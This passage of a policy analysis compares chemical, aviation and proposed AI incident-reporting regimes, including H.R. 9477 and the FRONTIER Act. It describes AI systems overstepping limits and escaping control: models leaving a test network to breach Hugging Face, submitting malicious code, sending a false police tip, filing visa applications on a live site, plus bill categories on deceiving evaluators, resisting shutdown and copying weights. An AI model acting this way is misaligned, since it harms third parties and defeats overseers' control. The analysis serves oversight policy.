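- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when he or she learned of it or should have done.

The ten-day limit means pilots write while they still remember the details. It also prevents them from waiting to see whether the FAA opens an investigation before deciding whether to file.

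The program excludes accidents because the National Transportation Safety Board investigates them and needs to know who was flying. It excludes crimes so that a smuggler cannot gain protection by filing a report. NASA leaves the names on accident and crime reports and forwards them to the responsible authorities. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, because otherwise a pilot could plan to break a rule and file a report afterwards.

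Courts have had to decide how careless an inadvertent act can be. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), an airline captain landed a Boeing 737 at the wrong airport in Wyoming. He had not meant to land there, but an appeals court held that his conduct was reckless and did not qualify for the waiver. The court contrasted a person who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee with one who leaves the cup on the edge of a table.

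The distinction would matter for the test intrusions of 2026. A developer that didn't know its test network had a fault resembles the first person, while one that had ignored earlier escapes resembles the second. The example developer has committed no violation, so it doesn't need a waiver, but it might still value the restriction on how its report can be used and the neutral recipient.

### What the reports show about safety

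Aviation workers trust the program enough to use it. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, including around 100,000 a year in recent years.

The evidence that immunity increases reporting is fairly good. In 1968 the FAA promised not to penalise people who reported near collisions in the air. Reports rose sharply, then fell again after the promise ended in 1971. The number of dangerous encounters is unlikely to have changed as abruptly, so the promise was probably the main cause of the change in reporting.

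It is much harder to show that the reports have made flying safer. Deaths per flight on US airlines have fallen enormously since the 1970s, but over the same period airlines introduced ground-proximity warnings, collision-avoidance equipment, better simulators and more reliable engines. The government also strictly regulates how companies build aircraft. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation's software rules as a model for AI developers because those rules require detailed documentation and outside checks throughout a program's life. Every airline operated under the same reporting system, so researchers can't compare them with similar airlines that had no such system. They can sometimes trace a specific improvement, such as a redrawn chart or a clearer runway sign, to particular reports.

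The reports also cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, as NASA warns users of the database. Reporting is voluntary, and a pilot who thinks radar recorded his mistake has a stronger reason to file than one who thinks nobody noticed. A rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous, or only that pilots expect the FAA to catch more mistakes. A government that received more reports of dangerous AI capabilities would have the same difficulty interpreting the increase.

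### Companies and individuals as reporters

The two systems differ on most of the points that matter for a finding about a model.

| | Section 8(e) | Aviation Safety Reporting System | The example finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mostly companies, because the law requires it | Individuals, by choice | A company, or possibly one of its engineers |
| Number of possible reporters | Every commercial maker, importer, processor and distributor of chemicals | Hundreds of thousands of aviation workers | Perhaps 5 to 15 companies |
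| Anonymity | The EPA knows who is reporting | NASA removes names before others see the report | Very hard to preserve |
| What leads to a report | Reasonable support for a conclusion of substantial risk | A mistake or hazard that the reporter thinks worth describing | No settled test |
| Protection for the reporter | Confidentiality for some business information | Anonymity, a use restriction and a waiver of some penalties | None designed for it |

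A pilot who reports a safety problem fears losing a licence, and a promise to protect it largely removes that fear. An AI developer that reports a dangerous capability, by contrast, faces risks from courts, competitors and several agencies, and no single agency could promise protection from all of them.

The FAA has a separate program for companies. An airline that discovers its own violation can disclose it to the agency under its own name, and the FAA will normally not seek a civil penalty if the airline corrects the problem. The program is much like the Justice Department's policy and has the same limitation for the example finding, because it applies only to violations.

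A system based on the NASA model might therefore suit a developer's employees better than the developer. An engineer who ran the hacking tests could describe them to a neutral body without approaching a regulator or her managers. But unlike a pilot, who usually describes his own mistake, she would be describing her employer's product, so the main threats to her would be dismissal and a lawsuit for breach of confidence. The government would have to protect her from a private company as well as from itself.

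### Anonymity among a few developers

NASA can keep a pilot's identity secret because many other pilots could have written the same report. Thousands of people fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so if a report about a missed turn at a busy airport leaves out the airline and the date, few readers could work out who the pilot was.

Only a few companies, perhaps 5 to 15, could have written a given report about a frontier model. Suppose a neutral body announced that an unnamed developer's model had combined three flaws to take control of widely used software. Officials and competitors would know roughly which companies had just finished training a large model and could probably narrow the list to two or three. Journalists would call each of them, and a company that declined to comment would attract suspicion. The engineer who raised the concern would be no harder to identify,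 since only a small team may have seen the results.

The neutral body could remove more detail, but the details that identify the developer are often the ones officials need. Officials would want to know which model has the ability, how well the company guards that model against theft and when customers will get it, and they might want to test it themselves. NASA rarely needs identifying details, because a hazard such as a confusing runway sign is the same whoever reports it.

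The three flaws in the example are more like the runway sign, because a software maker can repair them without learning who found them. An intermediary could therefore pass them on anonymously. If it also handled reports from many security researchers, the developer would be hidden among a much larger group. The model's general ability, however, cannot be reported without identifying the developer.

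A government could offer confidentiality in place of anonymity. The recipient would know the developer's identity but could not reveal it to agencies that might act against the developer. Exceptions would be hard to define. A recipient that could never pass on a name might know that a company was about to release a dangerous model and be unable to warn anyone who could stop it. But if it could pass on a name whenever it saw a serious risk, developers would lose their protection for the findings that matter most. NASA has a clear rule, which is to forward reports of accidents and crimes. Under that rule, the example finding would stay confidential however alarming it was, because it is neither an accident nor a crime.

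Choosing who receives the reports would also be difficult. Pilots trust NASA partly because it is separate from the FAA. The federal office that tests AI models is part of the Commerce Department, which can restrict those models. A developer would want a legal barrier between that office and the rest of the department, and might trust an office elsewhere in the government more.

### How clear the trigger is

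The NASA program does not need a precise trigger because it is voluntary. A pilot who is unsure whether an event matters can report it anyway. Under a mandatory duty, the company pays a penalty if it guesses wrong, so the trigger needs to be precise.

The phrase "substantial risk" in Section 8(e) is vague and needs guidance to make it usable. EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) lists, among other health effects, any instance of cancer, birth defects or death that strongly implicates one chemical or a few. Toxicologists also have established methods for animal studies and accepted ways to decide whether an increase in tumours is statistically significant.

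An AI agency could write similar guidance listing reportable findings, such as a model taking complete control of up-to-date, widely used software without human help. The agency would need to revise the list often, because an ability that is alarming one year may be common the next, whereas a chemical that causes cancer continues to do so. Test results also depend heavily on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model, so two companies with equally capable models could reach different conclusions about whether they had to report.

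The agency would also have to decide whether a developer may consider its safeguards when judging risk. A developer could argue that its model presents no substantial risk because filters will block hacking requests after release. For chemicals in development, the EPA required the report whatever the company believed about exposure. This is probably the better rule for models too, since the Fable jailbreak showed how much experts can disagree about whether a safeguard has held. The rule would produce some reports about models that never harm anyone, and developers would object to each of them, especially if a report could still lead to an order like the one Anthropic received.

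## The AI Incident Reporting Act: a duty to report with limits on use

On 25 June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9477, the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would give AI developers a duty to report and some protection when they do. American chemical companies must already report evidence of danger, but without protection, and pilots get protection for reports they make voluntarily. Under the bill, the developer in the example would have to describe its finding to the Commerce Department within seven days, and nobody could use the report as evidence against it. A developer that already knew of a dangerous capability would therefore have more reason to report it. But the bill would not require anyone to look for such capabilities, and the government could still restrict a model after reading about it.

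*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, cites an EU aviation regulation as evidence that a duty to report is compatible with not punishing people who report. Under the regulation, some reports are compulsory, identifying details are removed, and people who report are treated leniently.

### Which models the bill would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to set "capability or other thresholds" and to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The act itself sets no threshold for computing power or revenue. The secretary must give particular weight to whether a model has the kinds of capabilities that developers would have to report. The duty to report also covers a company whose changes to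 someone else's model push it over a threshold.

These rules could cover a small developer with an efficiently trained model, which SB 53 would not. But capability thresholds are hard to apply to new models. Commerce could not designate the example model by name, because it would not know the model existed. The regulations would have to designate a whole class, such as every model that passes a certain hacking test, and a developer would have to run the test to learn whether the law applied to its model. A threshold for computing power avoids this problem, since a developer knows how much it used without testing the model.

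If the regulations cover the example model, its developer could not wait until release to report, because the duty applies to anyone who "develops or trains" a covered model.

### What a developer would have to report

The bill lists seven kinds of "reportable activity":

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to escape human control, for instance by deceiving its evaluators, resisting shutdown or gaining unauthorised access to systems
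- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out of a test environment
- capabilities that could materially help attacks on important software, widely used digital infrastructure, industrial systems or critical infrastructure
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer has reason to think this could seriously affect national security or public safety
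- capabilities that could materially help people make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- lucky escapes, in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only chance or an outsider prevented it
- anything else related to serious harm that the secretary adds by regulation

The third item closely fits the example finding. The bill mentions the "chaining" of vulnerabilities, which the model did when it combined three flaws. The ability must also reach "a scale, speed, or level of sophistication" that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. A model that matches a few specialists at breaking into widely used software would probably qualify.

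The bill excludes some behaviour in tests from the first item on the list, about escaping control, but not from the others, even if the developer objects that the model only did what its testers asked. The exclusion applies only if the behaviour arose solely from an evaluation designed to produce it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act once deployed. The different treatment makes sense because a model that deceives its evaluators when a test pushes it to may never do so otherwise, whereas a model that breaks into a computer on request has shown that it can. Courts also generally presume that legislators who put an exclusion in one clause and leave it out of the next did so on purpose.

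The bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether a developer must report a capability that no one has used. The deadline runs from when the developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred", and a lawyer could argue that nothing has occurred until someone uses the capability. That reading would make the clauses on cyber and weapons capabilities almost pointless, and courts try to avoid such results. The bill also calls for a description of the "incident, behavior, or capability" and the date the developer discovered it, a date the example developer could supply. Congress could remove the doubt by writing "has occurred or been identified".

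The clause on lucky escapes covers near misses that the developer's safeguards did nothing to stop. For example, during the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code, which the maintainer refused. If the code would have posed a serious risk, Anthropic, the model's developer, might have had to report the episode. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which California officials considered outside SB 53, would probably fall under the first item, because the models circumvented the controls on a test that was not designed to make them escape.

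### The seven-day deadline and the penalties

Seven days is much less time than the developer would have in California or the EU. The first report may be incomplete, as long as the developer sends more information as it becomes available. Commerce must require faster reports where there is an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. It must tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about such a report within 48 hours.

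It is less clear when the seven days begin. The example model might succeed once on a Monday, fail for the rest of the week, and then succeed repeatedly after testers give it better tools. The developer could plausibly date its "reasonable belief" from the first success or from when its staff could repeat the result.

Commerce could fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. It could therefore fine a developer up to $200 million for failing to report for 100 days, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The department could also demand records and compel testimony. But the bill does not protect whistleblowers.

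### What nobody may do with a report

Subsection (d)(4) contains the main protection. Nobody may introduce the report as evidence, demand it in pre-trial discovery or otherwise use it in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it. The same rule covers any communication or material that the developer created solely to prepare or submit the report.

H.R. 9477 would keep the developer's letter out of the hospital's lawsuit entirely. Unlike SB 53, it would also stop the hospital's lawyers from demanding the company's own copy. They could still obtain the test logs, and probably an email in which an engineer told her manager about the result, because the developer did not create either solely for the report.

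The bill also bars federal, state and local governments from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. If a developer told Commerce that its model can break into hospital computers while assuring customers that it cannot, the Federal Trade Commission could not use the report to show that the company had lied. It would have to subpoena the test records and prove the case from those. The same restrictions apply to any agency that receives a report from Commerce, including law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

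The Act would also exempt reports from freedom-of-information laws, and submitting a report would not waive the developer's legal privilege or trade secret protection.

The protection applies only in cases against the developer itself. Shareholders who sued the chief executive personally, or prosecutors who charged an employee, could try to use the report against those individuals. The managers who decide what to tell the government may care more about their own legal risk than about the company's.

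The protection also differs from conditional immunity because it does not depend on good faith or promptness. Courts would have to exclude a late report from the hospital's lawsuit just as they would an early one. The aviation program, by contrast, waives a pilot's penalty only if the pilot files within ten days.

### The three exceptions

The first exception lets any agency use a report "to respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. Without it, officials who read that a model could disable hospitals might be unable to act. But it also removes much of the protection against regulation. The Commerce Department, which would receive the report directly under the bill, could presumably use it to justify an order like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026.

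Officials may also use a report to enforce the Act itself, which gives a developer that has missed the deadline a reason not to report at all. If it reports after 100 days, its report shows when it discovered the ability and so proves the violation. Chemical companies had the same reason to leave old studies in their files before the EPA offered its capped settlement in 1991. H.R. 9477 requires the secretary to consider good-faith efforts to comply when setting a fine, but it doesn't guarantee a lower fine for a developer that comes forward late.

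The last exception preserves liability for the underlying incident, conduct or capability if someone can prove it with information obtained independently of the report. A developer that released the example model without safeguards could therefore still lose the hospital's lawsuit.

### Comparison with immunity for compelled testimony

American criminal law has long used this kind of bargain. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may compel the testimony anyway if it grants "use and derivative use" immunity. Under this immunity, prosecutors may not use the testimony, or any evidence derived from it, in a criminal case against the witness. They may still bring charges, but they must prove that all their evidence came from sources independent of the testimony.

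That burden can be hard to meet. In 1990, an appeals court set aside Oliver North's Iran-Contra convictions because witnesses at his trial might have drawn on testimony he had given to Congress under immunity.

Like this arrangement, H.R. 9477 compels disclosure, limits its use and does not restrict independent evidence. But a company has no Fifth Amendment privilege, so Congress could require developers to report without offering anything in exchange, as it did with chemical companies. The use restriction is optional and meant to encourage candour, and Congress may make it as broad or as narrow as it likes. It is broader than *Kastigar* immunity in one way, because it applies to civil as well as criminal cases.

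The bill is less clear about evidence that someone finds because of a report. Suppose Commerce reads the developer's report and warns hospitals about the model, as the exception for public safety allows. A criminal later uses the model to attack one of those hospitals, and its lawyers remember the warning and ask the developer for its hacking test logs. The developer could argue that the lawyers did not find the logs "independently of the report". If a court applied *Kastigar* strictly, it might exclude the logs, and the hospital would be worse off than if the developer had never reported.

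The logs probably remain available as evidence, since the bill excludes only the report and material created for it. But the bill does not specify who has to prove that evidence is independent of the report. Congress could settle the matter by letting plaintiffs use any record that existed before the report, however they learned of it.

### When reporting becomes cheaper than silence

A use restriction can change a developer's decision, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a developer has discovered a reportable capability and expects reporting it to cost $90 million, of which $50 million is additional lawsuit losses caused by the report and $40 million is the cost of a delayed release. The developer thinks that if it stays silent, there is a 30 percent chance that officials will find out after 100 days and fine it the maximum of $2 million a day. The expected cost of silence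 is therefore 0.3 × 100 × $2 million, or $60 million.

| What the developer does | Expected cost if plaintiffs can use the report | Expected cost if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports | $90 million | $40 million |
| Tests and stays silent | $60 million | $60 million |
| Never tests | $0 | $0 |

Without the use restriction, staying silent costs $30 million less than reporting. Adding the restriction changes the decision by making reporting $20 million cheaper than silence, even though the penalty stays the same.

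With the protection, the government also does not have to be as good at catching violations. At $200 million for 100 days, a developer with an unprotected report would prefer to report only if it thought the chance of detection was above 45 percent, compared with 20 percent if the report were protected.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the developer expected Commerce to impose only half the maximum fine, silence would cost $30 million and would again be cheaper than reporting. Silence would also be cheaper if the developer feared an order that would cost it $70 million in delay, which the bill does nothing to prevent. For reporting to be cheaper, the use restriction also has to remove more than $30 million of the extra liability, and it might not if a public warning based on the report led plaintiffs to the test logs.

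### Why the bill does not reward testing

As the last row of the table shows, a developer that never tests has nothing to report and risks no delay. Protection for reports cannot fix this weakness, and the bill may even make testing less attractive. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that a company discovering alarming behaviour in tests may currently have no clear obligation to disclose it. The developer in the invented example can therefore test today and keep the result to itself without legal penalty.

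Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a test will reveal a reportable capability. A duty to report without protection would add an expected $30 million to the cost of testing, half the $60 million cost of staying silent. The use restriction would lower the added cost to $20 million, half the $40 million cost of reporting, so the duty would still discourage testing, but less.

Economists have studied this problem in other industries. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the brewing company Coors reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal emissions. When Coors disclosed the violation, the state sought more than $1 million in fines, although officials would never have known about it without the company's review.

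In their model, a company must investigate before it can correct a problem, but investigating also makes the government more likely to catch the problem. If the fine is set to give a company that investigates the right incentive to make repairs, the company will investigate too little, for two reasons. It worries about being fined for problems that are too expensive to fix. It also undervalues finding the problems it could fix, because the government would probably not have caught them if the company hadn't investigated.

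Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic solution is to impose higher fines on companies that have not investigated. An agency may not know which companies have investigated, but it can get a clue from how it discovers a violation. In their numerical example, the agency catches 30 percent of violators that have investigated and 15 percent of those that have not. Among the violators it catches, it finds revealing internal documents at 70 percent of those that have investigated and only 20 percent of those that have not. The agency can fine a company four-thirds of the harm when it finds such documents and eight times the harm when it does not. The expected fine then equals the harm whether or not the company has investigated, so a company no longer gains by remaining ignorant.

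An AI law could use the same idea by imposing a larger penalty when a released model turns out to be dangerous and its developer has no serious test records. H.R. 9477 does the reverse by penalising only developers that know something and fail to report it.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study companies that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a company reveals good results and hides bad ones. Its silence makes customers only somewhat suspicious, because the company may not have tested its product. When disclosure is mandatory, the company has to publish bad results too, so a test is worth less to it.

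In the paper's model, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth E(π(h)) − π(E(h)) to the company, where h is the expected harm from the product and π(h) is the company's profit when customers know h. The first term is the company's average profit across all possible results, and the second is its profit if nobody tests and customers assume an average level of harm. The company tests only if the test costs less than the difference. A test is worth more under voluntary disclosure because the company can withhold a bad result.

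Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and therefore more good news, which may outweigh the bad news that companies conceal. This argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because the bad news is what governments and hospitals need. If the results stay secret, more testing would help outsiders only if developers responded by adding safeguards. The model also concerns customers deciding whether to buy a product, whereas the hospital in the example never bought anything from the developer.

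Other work by Shavell makes the case against a reporting duty look even weaker. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers, because the freedom to stay silent encourages too much spending on information. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, could also encourage testing. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that it gives companies the right incentive in the model from *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992), but only because investigating does not increase a company's chance of being sued there. In the hospital's lawsuit, investigating would increase that chance, because the test logs are evidence.

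Developers would still do some testing. They measure how well their models write software because customers pay for that skill, and these tests would often reveal strong hacking ability. The ability to help make nerve agents has little commercial value, so a developer could skip testing for it with little effect on its business. The risk of deliberate ignorance is therefore probably greater for biological and chemical weapons than for hacking.

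The same weakness affects monitoring. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company did not detect it until late September. Under H.R. 9477 the seven-day deadline for a reportable event would run from when the developer knew of it or reasonably believed it had occurred, so slower monitoring would give a company more time after the event to report it.

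Polinsky and Shavell say mandatory disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could regulate testing perfectly, because companies could no longer choose to stay ignorant. They show why it can't with the example of US bicycle rules, which require makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Similarly, a regulator could require a hacking test and still miss an ability that appears only when testers give the model better tools. Even so, an imperfect duty to evaluate, like the EU's, would fill the largest gap in the bill. A smaller change would be to count the deadline from when the developer should have known of a capability, which is closer to how the EPA treats chemical companies.

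### Victims, regulators and vague triggers

People harmed by a model could object that the bill takes useful evidence away from them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. These details would help a plaintiff. A draft bill that a House Democrat circulated in October 2026 would instead make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

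The loss is smaller than it first appears, because a cautious developer would probably never have written the report without a duty to do so, and the hospital can still get the logs that existed before it. Victims do still lose something, since logs are long and technical, and the developer's plain explanation of them may be the document a jury would understand best. In return, hospitals may receive a warning in time to prevent the attack.

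Companies might also report facts in order to shield them. The bill limits this by protecting only material created for the sole purpose of reporting, so a company could not hide an old email by attaching it to a report. But it could tell its engineers to keep their notes brief and leave all the serious analysis to the team writing the report. A court would then have to judge whether that analysis had any other purpose, such as helping managers decide whether to release the model.

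Companies could also use reports to distract officials. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company may disclose minor problems to reduce scrutiny while it conceals serious ones. The example developer might send Commerce long reports about its model's modest abilities in chemistry and say little about hacking. The department could demand the underlying records, but only if someone there suspected that a report was incomplete.

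There is some evidence that limited protection works better than broad protection. Many American states have given companies legal privilege for their environmental audits, immunity from penalties for violations they report, or both. Guerrero and Innes studied industries across the states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while broad immunity increased it by weakening companies' reasons to prevent pollution. Factories differ from AI developers, and states that chose broad immunity may have been unusual in other ways. But the result supports the bill's approach of protecting the report while leaving the developer liable for its conduct.

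The main difficulty for regulators is that the bill does not define "regulate". If twenty reports persuaded Commerce to require every developer to guard its model weights more closely, a developer could argue that Commerce was using the developer's own report to regulate it. Commerce would probably win by replying that the rule prevents a risk to public safety, but that reply would work for almost any safety rule. The restriction is therefore unlikely to stop officials from acting on a serious danger. It is more likely to obstruct agencies with other concerns, such as deceptive advertising.

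Vague triggers could cause problems for developers as well as officials. In October Anthropic disclosed that, during a test, a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The model ignored the limits of its task, but anyone can fill in a public form, so lawyers could disagree about whether it had obtained unauthorised access or circumvented a safeguard. Facing a fine of up to $2 million a day, a developer might report every strange result, making the important ones harder to find.

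The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad triggers for mandatory reporting may discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early signs of danger. The bill's protections might add to this problem, since they cover only reports submitted "under this section". A report of a suspicion too weak to meet the definition could therefore be admissible in court. Moran's bill leaves most of this to Commerce, which must issue guidelines within 180 days and ensure that any regulations clearly describe the reportable categories. Congress could also extend the protection to any report that a developer reasonably believes the law requires.

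### The bill's status

H.R. 9477 went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day Moran introduced it. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed one sponsor and no amendments. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

Rep. Nathaniel Moran thought a separate reporting bill would have a better chance than a broad package, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Earlier in June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had published a draft of such a package, which also included incident reports to Commerce. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Moran's office, quotes support from the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for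 Secure AI. The Alliance later joined the November lawsuit against the largest developers, so at least one group that sues developers has backed a bill that would keep developers' reports out of court.

A month after introducing H.R. 9477, Moran co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would send incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security instead of Commerce. It would also require developers to preserve model weights and other forensic records, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

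The executive branch has also begun to build its own reporting system. Hoefer describes voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. It also covers near misses. The example finding is neither a control incident nor a near miss, because the model followed its instructions and stayed inside the closed network.

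## The FRONTIER Act and safe harbours tied to outside verification

H.R. 9477 would protect a developer's report, but a developer could avoid reporting by not testing. H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, would give outside experts access to the largest developers' models and records and have those experts report to the Commerce Department. It would make these verifiers, but not the developers, immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. It would not stop courts or agencies from using a developer's reports against that developer. Two state bills would have shielded developers in return for a safety certificate or published safety reports.

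### Who the bill would cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of any lower tier.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Report incidents and publish a report with each new model |
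| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework, hire an annual auditor and send Commerce summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Hire an independent verifier licensed by Commerce |

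Probably only about five companies would be in the top tier. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system.

### Incidents reportable within 72 hours

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The four kinds of incident are unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's deception of its developer. These are the same as in SB 53, except that the first two count even if nobody is killed or injured.

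Under this wider definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report its breach of Hugging Face, because its models left the test network. The company could have argued otherwise, since the bill does not define loss of control. The example developer would still have no incident to report, because its model stayed on isolated computers and did what the testers asked.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk fits the example finding better than the definition in California's SB 53 does. It includes the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by giving help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available. An attack directed by a criminal would therefore count, whereas LawAI reads SB 53 as excluding attacks that a person directs. Several of the bill's duties depend on this definition.

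### How the developer's own reports could reveal the finding

A large developer would have to send Commerce a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another schedule that Commerce accepts. As in California, the summary could describe the risk that a model escapes from the developer's systems and leave out the risk that customers misuse it.

The bill would also create a confidential channel for large developers to report catastrophic risk of any kind. The example developer could use it on the day of the test, but the bill would neither require nor reward doing so.

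The developer would have to send Commerce the test results by the time it released the model. It could redact sensitive parts of its public report but would have to give Commerce an unredacted copy. If it first released the model under confidentiality terms for security reasons, it could delay the public report as long as Commerce received the report by the time of that restricted release. Anthropic might have used this rule in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. SB 53 has no similar provision, so a developer that makes a restricted release in California may have to disclose the dangerous capability publicly while software makers are still fixing flaws.

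### The verifier's reports

The verifier for a very large developer would assess whether the company keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. It would report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

The verifier would also have to send a supplemental report if "emergent model capabilities", among other things, led it to decide that an earlier assessment no longer held. It would have seven days from that decision. For example, suppose a verifier concluded in January that a developer's controls were adequate, and the developer's testers discovered the hacking ability on 1 March:

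| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The model breaks into the test computers |
| 10 March | The verifier sees the test logs |
| 20 March | The verifier decides that its January assessment no longer holds |
| By 27 March | The verifier sends the supplemental report to Commerce and the developer |
| By 3 April | The developer tells the verifier what it will do |
| By 10 April | The verifier gives its opinion of the developer's plan |
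| By 17 April | The developer sends Commerce its response and the verifier's opinion |

The Commerce Department would learn of the finding less than four weeks after the test, even if the developer's managers preferred not to disclose it. The verifier would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

This route is less reliable than the timetable suggests. The developer must give the verifier access "upon request", but the bill does not clearly require the developer to volunteer a new result. The seven days begin when the verifier reaches its decision, so a slow verifier could delay the report by weeks without breaking the rule. The verifier might also decide that the isolated network and the planned safeguards still keep the risk acceptable. No supplemental report would then be due, and the finding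 might not appear until the next regular report, up to six months later.

The bill would not require smaller frontier developers to have a verifier. An engineer at such a company could not easily make up for the lack of one, because the channel for members of the public accepts only incident reports. The bill also does not protect whistleblowers from dismissal.

### Immunity for the verifier

Only people who suffer death or serious physical injury, or their representatives, could sue a licensed verifier over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, and only for wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of that term from a public health law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. Under that definition, the verifier must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that was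 very likely to outweigh any benefit. Plaintiffs would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They would also lose if the verifier had followed the bill's requirements and the department's rules.

Suppose criminals use the example model to shut down many hospitals at once, and more than 50 patients die. The patients' families could sue the verifier only under this exception, and the hospitals could not sue it for lost revenue or repair costs. If the criminals instead attacked one hospital and nobody was seriously hurt, the verifier might have less protection, because the immunity covers only losses from catastrophic risks.

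There is a reasonable argument for protecting verifiers. One lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a small testing firm, and few firms would take on the work if they might have to pay for damage done by someone else's product. But the immunity also covers careless work, for which the main sanction would be the loss of a licence. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had approved failed to keep risk acceptable, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to report problems in writing.

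### No immunity for the developer

The bill gives developers neither immunity nor a use restriction like the one in H.R. 9477. In the hospital's lawsuit, both the developer's and the verifier's reports to Commerce could be evidence. The verifier's reports might be more damaging, because an independent expert would have described the danger in plain language and sent the developer a copy, so the developer could hardly claim not to have known.

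The bill's confidentiality protections are also uneven. It exempts the verifier's reports and supporting material from federal freedom-of-information requests, but does not expressly exempt incident reports, internal-use summaries or voluntary reports about risk. To withhold those, Commerce would have to rely on general exemptions such as the one for trade secrets. A very large developer would also have to publish a redacted version of each regular assessment report within 30 days.

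State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports from both developers and verifiers. Florida's attorney general, who was seeking an injunction against OpenAI in September, could have asked for them. The bill does not restrict how an attorney general may use a report in other cases. A developer's lawyers would probably advise against volunteering anything that would reach an office already suing AI companies.

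The bill would also prevent states from filling some of these gaps. They could not impose new duties on developers to disclose test results or capabilities related to catastrophic risk, or to report testing events that bear on it. This would rule out a new state duty covering the example finding. Laws that apply to everyone would remain in force, so the hospital could probably still sue for negligence.

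### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has five main steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The secretary can skip this step if there is no time, but must explain why in writing.
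2. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request, show the developer the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making new findings.
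5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. A person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

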